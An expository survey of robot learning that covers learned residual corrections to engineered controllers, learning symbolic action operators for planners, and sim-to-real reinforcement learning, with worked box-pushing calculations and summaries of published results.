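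After 15,000 training steps on the real arm, the formula with the learned correction put 84.7% of throws of familiar objects into the right box, and 82.3% of throws of objects it had not met in training. The formula alone achieved 61.3% and 58.5%. In simulation, which had no air resistance, the gap for familiar objects was much smaller, with 88.6% for the combination and 82.6% for the formula alone. This suggests that on the real arm the correction made up for physics that the formula leaves out. Some of the gain may also come from the choice of grasp, since the program could learn to avoid grasps that make a throw unpredictable.

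Neural-Fly (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) combined a learned correction with the adaptive control of the 1980s. The team trained a neural network on 12 minutes of drone flight in different winds. In flight, the network stayed fixed, and the controller adjusted only the weights used to combine the network's outputs into an estimate of the wind's force. In winds of up to 12.1 m/s, the drone followed its path more closely than it did with established nonlinear and adaptive controllers. Guo and colleagues object that adaptive networks of this type make the controller more complicated and harder to tune.

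### Recent results on cars, legs and very small robots

Since then, most work has put residuals inside model predictive control. *Correcting Nominal Models with Learned Residuals for Aggressive Real-Time Control* (Teng, 2025) trains a network to correct the predictions of a simple car model that ignores forces. With the correction, the car strayed 54.3% less from its course and took 14.3% less time. The method still worked when the simple model had wrong parameters, so it is unclear how much that model was contributing.

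Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Residual Learning Framework to Enhance Model-Based Approach for Robust Locomotion*, added two learned corrections, or residuals, to the predictive controller of a 12 kg four-legged robot. The controller treats the robot as a single rigid body and chooses footsteps with a simple rule that assumes flat ground and no slipping. One network corrects where and when each foot comes down. The correct footsteps aren't known, so the researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning in simulation. The other network corrects the predicted motion of the body. A simulator can supply the correct motion, and the researchers trained this network on 10 million examples.

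The researchers then hung 6 kg on the head of the real robot. The training had included loads only on the trunk, and only up to 5 kg. With the predictive controller alone, the robot could not keep its posture. The correction to the predicted motion let it carry the load, but it began to sway and failed under further disturbances. With both corrections it stayed up, shortening its steps and moving its feet to stop the sway. In another trial, the researchers strapped 3 kg to the legs on one side, which was also outside the training conditions. A network trained to control the whole robot by itself followed the commanded speed much less well with this load, while the predictive controller with learned corrections followed it almost as well as before.

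A learned correction can need very little data when the engineered model already covers most of the physics. *Residual Model Learning for Microrobot Control* (Gruenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used 12 seconds of recorded movement to correct a simple model of a 1.43 g robot. The simple model already handled contact with the ground, so the correction only had to account for the robot's flexible joints. The "real robot" in this study was a more detailed simulation, because the researchers had no access to their laboratory during the pandemic.

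### How a correction can upset a stable controller

Engineers can often prove that a feedback controller is stable, but the proof doesn't automatically hold once a learned correction is added. Johannink and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for the robot arm's stability holds only if one neglects the learned correction.

A small calculation shows what can go wrong. While the arm pushes the box, suppose its feedback removes 80% of any speed error e in each cycle, so that e becomes 0.2e. A learned correction also reacts to the error and changes the speed by −1.3e. By itself it would turn e into −0.3e, which dies away too. Together they give

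e − 0.8e − 1.3e = −1.1e

The error now changes sign in every cycle and grows by 10% each time. Each part is stable alone and the sum isn't.

Training with both parts running would normally eliminate a correction like this, because the shaking would lower the reward. The danger comes later, if someone retunes the engineered controller or the robot reaches states that training didn't cover, where the network's output is as arbitrary as its prediction at 3 m/s.

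The simplest remedy is to cap the correction. If the network can change the speed by at most ρ in one cycle, the size of the next error is at most 0.2|e| + ρ. Over repeated cycles, the error settles to ρ/0.8 or less. With a cap of 0.04 m/s, the speed error therefore settles within 0.05 m/s, whatever the network outputs. However, the network cannot correct anything that needs a change of more than 0.04 m/s.

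In *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) worked out such a cap for a six-joint arm. The arm has a predictive controller and a disturbance observer, a program that estimates unexpected forces. The observer compares the torque the controller commanded with the torque that the rigid-body equation requires for the measured motion. It filters out fast changes to suppress noise, so it misses fast disturbances, and a network is trained by reinforcement learning to cancel the remaining disturbance.

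Their proof follows the cost V that the predictive controller minimises. In each cycle V changes by at most

−c‖x‖² + γ‖d‖

where ‖x‖ is the size of the tracking error and ‖d‖ that of the disturbance left over after all corrections. The constant c measures how strongly the controller pulls the arm back, and γ how strongly a disturbance pushes it away. Kim, Kwon and colleagues pick a target error r and set aside enough of the controller's pull to deal with the disturbance at that error. The rest is available to the network, whose torque may not exceed

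ρ = (c/γ)(‖x‖² − r²)

when the error is larger than r, and must be zero otherwise. V then cannot rise while the error exceeds r, even if the network pushes in exactly the wrong direction. This assumes that the disturbance stays within the amount set aside for it.

The exact cap was too strict to use. For a typical error of 0.1 it allows about 0.04 N·m, while the disturbances are on the order of newton metres. The researchers therefore multiplied the cap by 3.5 and added an upper limit of 3 N·m. By their formula, the region in which the proof confines the error then grows from r to √(r² + 3γ/c). With their constants of r = 0.05, c = 9.65 and γ = 2.02, that is about 0.79, or sixteen times the target. Such a loose guarantee rules out a runaway but ensures little accuracy. The proof also depends on V having certain properties in a region that nobody has calculated, and c and γ are percentiles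 from simulated runs rather than true worst cases.

The experimental results are more encouraging than the theoretical guarantee. In simulation, the researchers replaced the network with a program that always pushed as hard as it could in the direction of the disturbance. The error stayed within the theoretical limit with the cap but grew strongly without it. On the real arm, over ten trials, the trained network reduced the average error from 25.7 to 18.5 mm on a circular path and from 27.8 to 23.1 mm on a figure of eight. The cap also helped during training. Without it, the reward collapsed once and took tens of iterations to recover.

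A learned correction can also be applied before the predictive controller chooses forces. Kim, Kang and colleagues warn that a correction added directly to joint commands bypasses the controller's check that a movement is feasible. Their two networks instead change the planned footsteps and the predicted motion, and the controller then searches for forces within its usual limits. In simulation with the heaviest load, this design succeeded in 58% of runs, against 3% for a variant that adjusted joint positions directly. The variants also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the placement of the correction caused the difference. A wrong prediction can still lead the controller to choose the wrong forces. The researchers also smooth the correction to the predicted motion, because sudden jumps in it would disturb the robot. A safety filter that checks the final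 command would add separate protection.

### When the correction has become the main source of behaviour

A learned "correction" can replace the engineered command entirely, although the word suggests a small adjustment to something that already works. If the network's output is not capped, the network can learn to cancel u_engineered in the sum u_engineered + u_learned and substitute its own command. The diagram of the controller would look the same in either case.

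Switching off each part in turn is more informative than comparing the sizes of the two commands. For the mark at 0.729 m, the learned part supplies only 0.23 of the 2.0 m/s, but without it the box misses by 13 cm. On the throwing arm with unfamiliar objects, the formula alone reached 58.5% accuracy, and a network that chose the whole speed, after learning to imitate the formula, reached 52.0%. Together they reached 82.3%, so neither was the main source of the accuracy. For the four-legged robot under the heaviest simulated load, the engineered controller alone never succeeded. A network alone succeeded in 28% of runs, but largely by ignoring the commanded speed to avoid falling.

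Whether the network or the hand-written controller contributes more can also depend on the situation. In the block task, switching off the network made no difference to the success rate when the blocks were aligned, but removed nearly all the successes when they were turned. The nudging was also a new kind of behaviour, since the hand-written controller only moved towards the gap. In the trials with turned blocks, the network seems to have been the main source of the robot's behaviour, although the hand-written controller brought the gripper to the blocks.

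TossingBot's network was more constrained. It could choose where to grasp and how fast to throw, but the engineers had fixed the release point and angle, so training could not produce an overarm throw. An engineer can therefore learn more about possible behaviour from the restrictions on the learned part's output than from the label "residual". Suppose the program can correct the box's speed by at most 0.3 m/s in either direction. For the mark at 0.729 m, the release speed must then lie between 1.47 and 2.07 m/s, and the longest possible slide is 1.00 m according to the constant-friction formula. The real maximum is shorter because the mat slows fast boxes more than the formula assumes. Without the cap, only the strength of the arm limits how far the box can go.

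## Learning the effects of actions for planning

A robot that has to fetch a box from another room must decide which actions to take and in what order. Predicting every turn of its wheels over the whole job would take far too long, so many planners use a coarser model made of predicates, such as "the box is in room 2", and operators, which are symbolic descriptions of actions. Engineers usually write the operators by hand, but a program can also learn them from recorded attempts.

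### Shakey's plans

Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, describes its software as a stack of levels. At the bottom, simple commands rolled the vehicle or tilted the camera. Ready-made actions, such as pushing an object or going to a place, were above these and had some error correction built in. A planner named STRIPS put the actions in order, and a program named PLANEX carried out and monitored the plan.

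STRIPS worked on Shakey's store of logical facts. Each operator had preconditions, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give this one for pushing object b through door d from room r1 to room r2:

PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2)

Needs: b is in r1, the robot is in r1, and d connects r1 with r2

Deletes: the old locations of b and of the robot

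Adds: b is in r2, and the robot is in r2

Every fact outside the two lists stays the same. Suppose the robot is in room 1, the only box is in room 2, and the goal is to have a box in room 1. STRIPS works backwards from the goal and finds an operator that adds the missing fact, PUSHTHRU. This operator requires the robot to be in room 2, which isn't true yet, so that becomes a new subgoal. Another operator, GOTHRU, takes the robot through a door, and its preconditions already hold. The plan is to go through the door and push the box back through it. Usually several operators could add a missing fact, so the program has to search a tree of alternatives.

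SRI's aims in 1966 already included improving performance with training, and Shakey did learn plans. After solving a problem, the software replaced the specific box, door and rooms with variables and stored the result as a macro-operator, a sequence of actions. STRIPS could later use the whole sequence as a single step, or use only part of it. The stored plan also recorded which facts each remaining step relied on, which helped PLANEX handle unexpected events. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that plans to push a box under a window but finds another box already there. PLANEX would use that box instead and continue the plan.

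Engineers wrote Shakey's operators; the robot did not learn them. For PUSHTHRU, they wrote the lists and also programmed the pushing. A macro-operator only combines what its operators already contain, so if PUSHTHRU is inaccurate for heavy boxes, every stored plan that uses it has the same error.

The engineers also simplified the surroundings to suit the software. They built the objects as plain blocks and wedges, painted them red, grey or white, chose a floor without visible markings and used lighting that produced almost no shadows. Rodney Brooks later argued for the opposite compromise, in which robots do simple tasks in surroundings that have not been simplified.

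### Ten pushes and a missing predicate

To learn an operator, a program needs a record of the action and of the facts before and after it. The program puts facts that became true on the operator's add list and facts that became false on its delete list. It then collects all the attempts that had the same effect and keeps the facts that held before every one of them as the operator's preconditions. Finally, it replaces the names of particular objects with variables, as Shakey's software did with plans.

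Suppose the robot pushes ten boxes, each of which starts at the door:

| Pushes | Hand behind box | Lamp on | Heavy | Box at mark afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 to 8 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 9 and 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the eight successful pushes, "box at door" became false and "box at mark" became true, so those changes are the effect of the push. Before all eight, the box was at the door and the hand was behind it. The lamp was off for three of them, so the lamp's state can't be a precondition.

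If the robot has no predicate for "heavy", pushes 9 and 10 look just like pushes 1 to 5, so the program can only record that a push moves the box with probability 0.8. If the robot has the predicate, the program can add "not heavy" to the preconditions, and the resulting rule fits all ten pushes exactly.

The probability of 0.8 can also cause planning errors. If the planner treats each push as an independent chance, it calculates that at least one of three pushes will succeed with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. But light boxes move at the first push and heavy ones never move, so the true probability is still 0.8, the share of light boxes. If half of the next delivery is heavy, the probability falls to 0.5, although nothing about pushing has changed.

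Adding every predicate anyone can think of causes a different problem, because irrelevant ones can fit the data by chance. An irrelevant predicate that is true half the time has a 1 in 512 chance of separating these two failures from the eight successes. With 500 such predicates, about one would do so, and the program couldn't distinguish it from "heavy". The data also don't show whether the hand needs to be behind the box, because it always was, and testing this would require a push from the wrong side.

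### Rules for actions that don't always work

In *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007) learned probabilistic rules in a simulated world of blocks with realistic physics. Stacks could fall over, and the gripper worked only on medium-sized blocks and was unreliable even with those. Each rule gives the conditions for an action and a few possible outcomes with their probabilities. A "noise" outcome covers whatever is too rare or too complicated to describe, such as the many ways in which a stack can collapse. The rules therefore give a planner the probability of a noise outcome but not where the blocks will end up.

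The rules can also refer to objects that the command doesn't mention. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) gives the example of grabbing a ball, where the rule picks out a cube as the object below the ball. This keeps the rules short, because the action doesn't need an extra argument for every object it might disturb.

The algorithm of Pasula and colleagues chooses among possible rules by balancing how well they explain the examples against how complicated they are. It also invents predicates. Rules that used only "on", "clear" and "in hand" could not express that a block placed on a tall stack is likely to bring the stack down. The algorithm can define the height of a block through the blocks beneath it, and "clear" as having nothing on top. *Learning Planning Rules in Noisy Stochastic Worlds* (Zettlemoyer, Pasula and Kaelbling, 2005) had already shown how to learn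 such derived predicates together with the rules.

This wouldn't solve the problem of the heavy box, because the robot can't work out a weight from facts about positions. It would need a new measurement, such as the force at its hand. Pasula and colleagues also assume that the program perceives every relevant fact correctly, an assumption they call "ultimately indefensible".

### Choosing a grip

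In *Learning Symbolic Operators for Task and Motion Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2021) learned operators for planners that also have to deal with geometry. In these systems, a symbolic planner proposes an outline, such as "pick up the object, then place it on the shelf". A lower-level program then tries grips and positions in a simulator until it finds some that work. If it finds none, the symbolic planner proposes another outline. According to Silver and colleagues, all popular systems of this kind relied on hand-written operators.

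In one of their test problems, the robot can put an object into an open box while holding it from above, but it must hold the object from the side to put it on a shelf with a ceiling. The operator for picking up doesn't specify the exact grip, so the same action has several outcomes. In their worked example, it produces a grip from above with probability 0.15 and a grip from the side with probability 0.38. The simulator is deterministic, so the outcomes vary only because the predicates leave out detail, as with the heavy box.

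The program uses these probabilities only to discard rare outcomes. It then turns each remaining outcome into a separate operator, so that the planner can specify a grip from the side and leave the lower-level program to find one. This works because the robot can choose its grip. It would not work for outcomes that depend on something the robot can't choose, such as the weight of a box it is pushing.

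In three test domains, the learned operators substantially outperformed several alternatives, including neural networks that guided the search without predicting the effects of actions. Bora and Ugur (2026), in *Macro-Operator Generation and Predicate Selection for TAMP Operator Learning*, later ran the same method on three domains with fairly short plans, where it solved at least 99.6% of problems. They also tested it in a simulated kitchen, where a robot had to pick up, chop, cook and plate six to eight ingredients. The method learned the kitchen's operators but solved none of the problems, because the plans ran to about 56 steps and the search became too large. On one problem, it had found no plan after 30 minutes.

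Bora and Ugur's remedy was a new version of Shakey's macro-operators. Their program looks for pairs of actions in which one makes a fact true and the next makes it false again. Picking up a block, for example, adds the fact "holding the block", and stacking it removes that fact. The program joins the pair into one action and learns its preconditions and effects as it would for any other action. With these macros, the planner solved all 1,000 kitchen runs in about a twentieth of a second each. However, the training demonstrations came from a planner that already had the correct operators, which somebody had written by hand. On a new job, the robot would need successful examples from elsewhere, perhaps from a person guiding it.

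### Learning exceptions on a real arm

In *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026) let the robot collect its own examples. They studied actions whose effects depend on the circumstances. Wiping a plate with a sponge cleans it unless the sponge is dirty, in which case the plate gets dirtier. If a can is standing on the plate, wiping also knocks the can off, although the command refers only to the sponge and the plate. People supply the predicates and the available actions, and the robot must learn the actions' preconditions and effects.

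For each fact that an action might change, the program starts with the simplest guesses: the action leaves the fact alone, always makes it true or always makes it false. It adds conditions only when the data justify them, and ranks the guesses by the score

α^(number of conditions) × ε^(number of wrong predictions)

where α and ε lie between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.1 and ε is 0.2. After one failed push of a heavy box, "a push always moves the box" scores 0.2, and "a push moves the box unless it is heavy" scores 0.1. The program keeps the simpler rule, since the failure could be a sensor error. After two such failures the scores are 0.04 and 0.1, and the rule with the condition wins.

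The program also chooses what to try next, selecting the actions or short sequences of actions for which its best guesses make the most conflicting predictions. If both heavy boxes happened to be red, "heavy" and "red" would explain the failures equally well, and pushing a light red box would decide between them. Choosing experiments this way rules out accidental matches much faster than waiting for the right box to turn up. To explain what happened to the can, the program searches for a chain of facts that connects it to an object in the command, and finds that the can is on the plate.

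In simulation, the program was allowed 100 actions to learn each of six domains. Planning with the models it learned solved at least 96% of the test tasks in five domains and 70% in the sixth. Conditional-SAM, the strongest of the rival methods, learned from demonstrations by a planner that had the correct model. Conditional-SAM did about as well in two domains, but solved only 82%, 60%, 10% and 0% of the tasks in the other four.

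Jewett and colleagues repeated the test on a real Kinova arm with a camera. One job was stacking blocks, some of which were magnetic and stuck together, and the other was wiping plates. After 250 practice actions on each job, the robot solved all ten block tasks and all five wiping tasks. With a model that lacked conditional effects, it solved 20% of the block tasks and 40% of the wiping tasks. Fifteen tasks is a small number, and the researchers had designed both jobs around conditional effects, so the simpler model was likely to do badly. The comparison with two other methods that can learn such effects is more informative. Both used the same recorded actions, but about 5% of the robot's observations or movements went wrong, and neither method could handle the errors. In the block job, neither produced a model that led to any plan.

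### Predicates without names

A program can also find its own predicates. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026), Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how blocks move when a simulated arm picks one up and places it. The network represented each block, and each pair of blocks, using only zeros and ones. Training favours bits that help to predict movement, and the researchers treated these bits as predicates. Their program obtained probabilistic operators by counting which bits changed after each action.

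The data came from 160,000 random interactions. For the tests, the researchers scattered two to four blocks, applied up to five random actions and asked the planner to reproduce the resulting arrangement to within 5 cm. When the planner considered only the most frequent outcome of each action, it solved 62.4% of one-action problems and 22.3% of five-action problems. When it also considered the rarer outcomes, it solved 71.7% and 28.9%.

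A separate network, not limited to zeros and ones, then checked each plan by predicting the blocks' positions. Plans that passed the check succeeded 94.2% of the time. If none passed, the program searched through predicted positions instead of symbols. The system solved 60% of the five-action problems, or 72% if it could observe the blocks again and replan after an action. The main benefit of the symbols was speed. In a timing test, searching with symbols was enough for about 60% of the problems and took 0.006 seconds on average, while searching through predicted positions took 0.93 seconds on the same problems.

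Kilic, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction for Robotic Manipulation Planning*, trained a network to discover codes for actions as well as objects. Object codes have three bits and action codes have five, allowing eight kinds of object and 32 kinds of action. The network learned from position, force and contact readings of 5,000 random pushes and pick-and-place movements by a simulated arm. On familiar objects, a planner using the codes stacked successfully in 40 to 70% of trials, depending on the object. Diffusion Policy, which generates movements directly without planning, succeeded in 17 to 38%. On an unfamiliar cylinder, their success rates were nearly the same, at 43% for the planner and 42% for Diffusion Policy.

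The codes can capture differences in behaviour that a picture doesn't show. From a depth image alone, the network classed a ring as a ball. After three trial movements, the program classed it with the cube, because the ring didn't roll freely when the arm pushed it. Stacking was more successful with the new class.

A heavy box would be harder because it looks exactly like a light box of the same shape, so the network would give both the same code. Trial pushes could reveal the difference, but the program can only choose among codes it learned in training. If every training object moved when the arm pushed it, perhaps none of the eight codes would fit a box that stays put.

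### What a planner's predicates leave out

Whoever chooses the predicates decides which goals and prohibitions people can give the planner. Without a predicate for "heavy", nobody can ask it to put heavy boxes on the bottom shelf. Nor can it plan to avoid a situation that its predicates can't describe. A limit on motor force could still stop the robot from straining at a heavy box at run time, but the planner couldn't take weight into account when choosing which box the robot should lift.

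Some of the predicates that matter most to people describe properties that don't affect how objects move. A fragile box slides like a sturdy one. A network that keeps only what helps to predict movement is therefore unlikely to learn "fragile" unless something breaks during training and the sensors register it. Predicates that people supply can be lost in a similar way. To speed up planning, Bora and Ugur's program deletes every predicate that appears in no learned operator, except those in the goal, which the planner needs in order to reach it. Predicates used in prohibitions would need the same exception.

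A predicate also needs a definition. Suppose the engineer defines "heavy" as more than 20 kg because the arm can push with 40 N and the floor's friction coefficient, μ, is 0.20. The friction force is μmg, so the arm can push boxes of up to 20.4 kg on this floor. On a floor where μ is 0.30, which the engineer may have had no say in choosing, the limit drops to 13.6 kg. The robot can no longer push a 15 kg box, although the box is still "not heavy", so the rule that fitted ten pushes exactly is now unreliable.

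Designers can specify the predicates and let the robot learn the movements. In *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026), people write the preconditions and effects of each skill, and the robot practises the movements that achieve them. For example, the stated effect of one skill is that the toaster is on, and the robot has to learn how to press the lever. Given 30 practice attempts, a real robot arm chose to work on making toast. Given 60, it chose to practise opening and closing a microwave to make oatmeal, which earned a higher reward. The amount of practice available therefore helps determine which skills the robot becomes good at.

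### Can people read discovered predicates?

Learned operators are generally readable if people named their predicates. For example, one of Bora and Ugur's macros picks up a block from another block and stacks it on a third. Its learned preconditions are that the hand is empty, the first block is on the second, and nothing is on the first or the third. An engineer can check these preconditions against common sense, although the names may still mislead, as "heavy" does on the rough floor.

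Discovered predicates have no names, so a person has to work out what they mean. One way is to collect all the scenes in which a bit is 1 and look for what they have in common. Kilic and colleagues plotted the movement that each action code produces for a cube, and the plot clearly separates pushes from lifts. But this kind of interpretation depends on the examples. If every heavy box in the collection is also large, a bit that tracks size will look like one that tracks weight. Dogangun and colleagues' operators are even harder to interpret, because their preconditions include the entire coded scene, even the parts that don't matter. Neither group tested whether people could use the codes to predict what the robot would do.

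People can set goals without understanding the bits, because they can arrange the blocks as they want them and let the network encode the scene. Prohibitions are harder to specify, because a rule such as "never put a large block on a small one" covers countless scenes and no single example conveys it. In the system of Dogangun and colleagues, a programmer could instead apply a written rule to the positions that the checking network predicts. The rule would bypass the discovered predicates and be only as reliable as those predictions.

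People can also name a predicate and label examples of it, so that the robot learns to recognise it. Dogangun and colleagues mention a 2013 method by Kulick and others in which the robot arranges objects in various ways and asks a person for the labels. They object that needing human labels limits how far such methods can scale. That may be decisive for a warehouse with thousands of predicates, but labelling examples of "fragile" or "person in the doorway" seems a modest effort if it lets people forbid something.

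## Trial and error inside a simulator that engineers build

Gao and colleagues note that practice on a real robot takes time, equipment and human supervision, and that a failure can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. A simulated robot can fall over as often as necessary, and a computer can run thousands of copies of it at once. Many teams therefore build a simulator and use a learning algorithm to find the behaviour there by trial and error.

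### The training loop

The robot maker Figure taught its humanoid robot to walk by trial and error in a simulator. According to Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single neural network controls thousands of simulated robots in parallel, which produces years of simulated experience in a few hours.

In each cycle, the network chooses an action for every copy of the robot, and the simulator calculates the next state and the reward. Figure's reward favours movements that resemble recorded human walking, follow the commanded speed, save power and withstand shoves and rough ground. After a batch of attempts, the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more likely. The copies then start again with the updated network. Once the reward stops rising, engineers load the network onto the real robot, where sensors and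 motors take the simulator's place. If the network works there without further training, researchers call the transfer "zero-shot".

The policy for the box can be very small, just an average release speed with a little random variation around it. Suppose the engineer simulates a floor with μ = 0.30, places the mark 17 cm from the release point, and sets the reward to minus the squared distance between the mark and where the box stops. The average starts at 0.60 m/s. One copy of the robot releases its box at 0.55 m/s and the box slides 5.1 cm, while another releases at 0.65 m/s and its box slides 7.2 cm. Both fall short, but the faster push earns more reward, so the algorithm raises the average. After many rounds the average settles at 1.0 m/s.

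On the real floor, where μ is 0.20, that box overshoots the mark by 8.5 cm, just as it did when the engineer used the slide formula. Trial and error found the speed without anyone solving an equation, but the simulator still used the wrong coefficient. Researchers call such a drop in performance from simulation to hardware the sim-to-real gap.

### A range of floors instead of one

Domain randomisation is the most common remedy. Each simulated robot gets slightly different physics, and the algorithm looks for one policy that does well on average across all of them. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's formula adds up a policy's value over all possible worlds, weighting each world by P(w), the probability of meeting it. In domain randomisation, the ranges the engineer chooses for the physics take the place of P(w).

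Suppose the engineer lets μ vary uniformly between 0.1 and 0.4. With D for the distance to the mark and E for an average over that range, the mean squared error is smallest when

v² = 2gD × E[1/μ] / E[1/μ²]

Here E[1/μ] is (ln 4)/0.3 = 4.62 and E[1/μ²] is 25, so the best single speed is 0.785 m/s. At that speed, the box stops at 0.157 m on the real floor, 1.3 cm short.

| Friction in the simulator | Learned speed (m/s) | Stopping point on the real floor (m) |
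|---|---|---|
| 0.30 only | 1.00 | 0.255 |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.250 |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.785 | 0.157 |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.163 |

The second row shows that a range helps little if it doesn't include the real floor. A range that is too wide also makes the policy less accurate. At 0.785 m/s, the box goes 14 cm too far on the most slippery floor in the 0.10 to 0.40 range and stops 9 cm short on the roughest, so the policy gives tolerable results on most floors but is exact on very few.

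Squaring the error also lowers the best speed, because it gives extra weight to the long overshoots on slippery floors. With a reward of minus the unsquared distance from the mark, the best speed would have been 0.82 m/s and the box would have stopped on the mark, but only by luck. The best speed under that rule is the one for the geometric mean of the two friction limits, and √(0.1 × 0.4) happens to be 0.20.

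### Measured motors and remembered slides

Engineers can also make the simulator more accurate with data from the robot. The best-known early example is ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Rigid-body equations described its legs well, but the software and motors that turned commands into torques were hard to describe. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) kept the equations for the legs and their contact with the ground. For the motors, they trained a neural network, the "actuator net", on measurements from the physical robot and ran it inside the simulator.

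A policy trained in this hybrid simulator made ANYmal run 25% faster than its previous record, and another got it back on its feet after a fall. The researchers could switch between behaviours by loading different network weights. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the trained network took about 25 microseconds to choose an action, much less time than methods that use a model while the robot moves.

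Kaufmann and colleagues applied a similar idea to drones in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). They first trained a policy in simulation, then recorded real flights and fitted residuals to the simulator's errors in how the drone moved and how it estimated its own position. After further training in the corrected simulator, the policy won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The races all took place on one indoor course, and the residuals came from flights there.

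A policy can also adjust to conditions that nobody measured beforehand if its inputs include the recent past. In *RMA* (2021), Kumar, Fu and colleagues trained such a policy for a small four-legged robot. In simulation, the policy first receives the true friction, load and similar quantities, compressed into a short list of numbers. A second network then learns to estimate this list from the last half second of joint readings and commands, using the true list from the simulator as the training target. On the real robot, the policy has only the second network's estimate, which changes as soon as the ground or the load affects the legs differently.

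For the box, one remembered slide is enough. If a push at speed v sent the box a distance d, the right speed for a mark at distance D is

v × √(D/d)

After the first box, pushed at 0.785 m/s, stopped at 0.157 m, this gives 0.82 m/s for the second box, which stops on the mark. A network trained on many simulated floors could learn this relation without producing a friction coefficient. The network would then be harder to supervise than an adaptive controller, because the engineer would have no μ to inspect or to keep between 0.10 and 0.50.

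The network would also be limited to the kinds of floor in the simulator. On the rubber mat from the section on residuals, where fast boxes slow down disproportionately, a box pushed at 0.785 m/s slides 0.154 m, as it would on an ordinary floor with μ = 0.204. If the next mark is 1.352 m away, the learned relation gives 2.33 m/s and the box stops at 0.92 m, 43 cm short. Randomising μ over a wider range wouldn't help, because none of the simulated floors slows fast boxes disproportionately.

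### SONIC and the imitation of human movement

Until recently, teams wrote a separate reward for each humanoid skill, such as walking or getting up. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used one reward for all skills, which the robot earned by copying recorded human movements. The team, at NVIDIA, started with about 700 hours of motion-capture recordings and used a program to convert them to the proportions of the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. They then removed movements the robot could not perform, such as climbing stairs, which left 611 hours.

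In the simulator, the policy receives the recorded movement to copy and the robot's last ten sets of joint and balance readings. It outputs target angles for the joints, and simple feedback controllers drive the motors towards them. The reward rises as the position and speed of each body part get closer to those in the recording, and falls if the motion is jerky. The training program varies the physics, shoves the robot from time to time and distorts the recorded movements. It also picks a movement more often if the robot has been failing at it.

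A second network, called the critic, estimates how much reward will follow, so the algorithm can measure whether an attempt went better than expected. The critic can use information the real robot won't have, such as its exact speed, because only the policy runs on the robot. The largest training run used 128 graphics processors for seven days.

In the simulator used for training, the policy completed 99.6% of clips showing kinds of movement that were absent from training. An attempt failed if the height of the robot's pelvis, hands or feet was ever more than 25 cm off. In MuJoCo, a different simulator, the policy completed 98.5% of the same clips. Almost four times as many clips failed, although the robot and the task were the same, which gives some idea of how much a policy can depend on the simulator it was trained in.

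The researchers then ran 124 movements on the real robot, once each, and it completed 123. Its body parts were on average 25.7 mm from their targets, compared with 22.3 mm in simulation. The upper-body error barely changed, but the error at the feet rose from 29.0 to 53.7 mm. The feet touch the ground, and contact is hard to simulate accurately. These errors are relative to the robot's own body, so they don't measure how far it drifted across the room. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may lose its balance in very dynamic movements and that they have not dealt formally with safety.

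SONIC, which learned in simulation to keep the robot balanced, copies movements that come from another source. This can be a person in a virtual-reality headset, a text prompt or a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The researchers trained such a model on recordings of people steering the real robot remotely. It succeeded in 75% of attempts on average over five tasks. The hardest task was to pick up a soda can, open a bin with a foot pedal and throw the can in, and the model succeeded in six out of ten attempts.

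### FetchMan and the limits of imitation

Simulation has been slower to succeed with tasks where the robot must find and handle objects, because the policy must interpret camera images and the contacts are more complicated. Several groups split the training into two stages. In *Visual Sim-to-Real at Scale for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, a teacher policy with full knowledge of the simulated scene first learns by reinforcement learning. A student policy that sees only camera images then learns to imitate the teacher, using up to 64 graphics processors. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, also used a teacher and a student for a humanoid that works from images. Lin, Sachdev and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids*, trained a two-handed robot to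 lift boxes and pass objects from one hand to the other.

Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FetchMan*, criticise earlier humanoid systems for learning in a narrow range of surroundings. Their robot, also a Unitree G1, has to walk up to a bowl and pick it up in rooms it has never seen. The training data came from more than 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes. In each episode, the program also varied the textures, lighting, camera lenses, camera positions and table height.

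Ten times a second, the policy outputs 15 numbers: a walking speed and direction, a body height, and targets for the waist, right arm and gripper. SONIC, which stays unchanged throughout, turns the walking commands into leg movements. Leaving the legs to SONIC makes learning manageable, but it also means the robot can't widen its stance to reach further or brace itself against a heavy object.

Engineers first wrote a program that reads a bowl's exact position from the simulator and makes the robot walk to the bowl, reach, lower its hand, close the gripper and lift. A neural network then learned to imitate the program's demonstrations using only camera images and joint readings. It succeeded in 40% of simulated tests when trained on 5,000 demonstrations and in 67% when trained on 50,000. Increasing the number to 150,000 made no difference.

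Rayyan and colleagues attribute this to the network lacking information about which phase it is in. The written program tracks the phase and switches from walking to reaching at a definite moment. The network has no memory, so it has to infer the phase from a single moment's images and readings. It often reached as soon as it got near the bowl, while still too far away, and missed.

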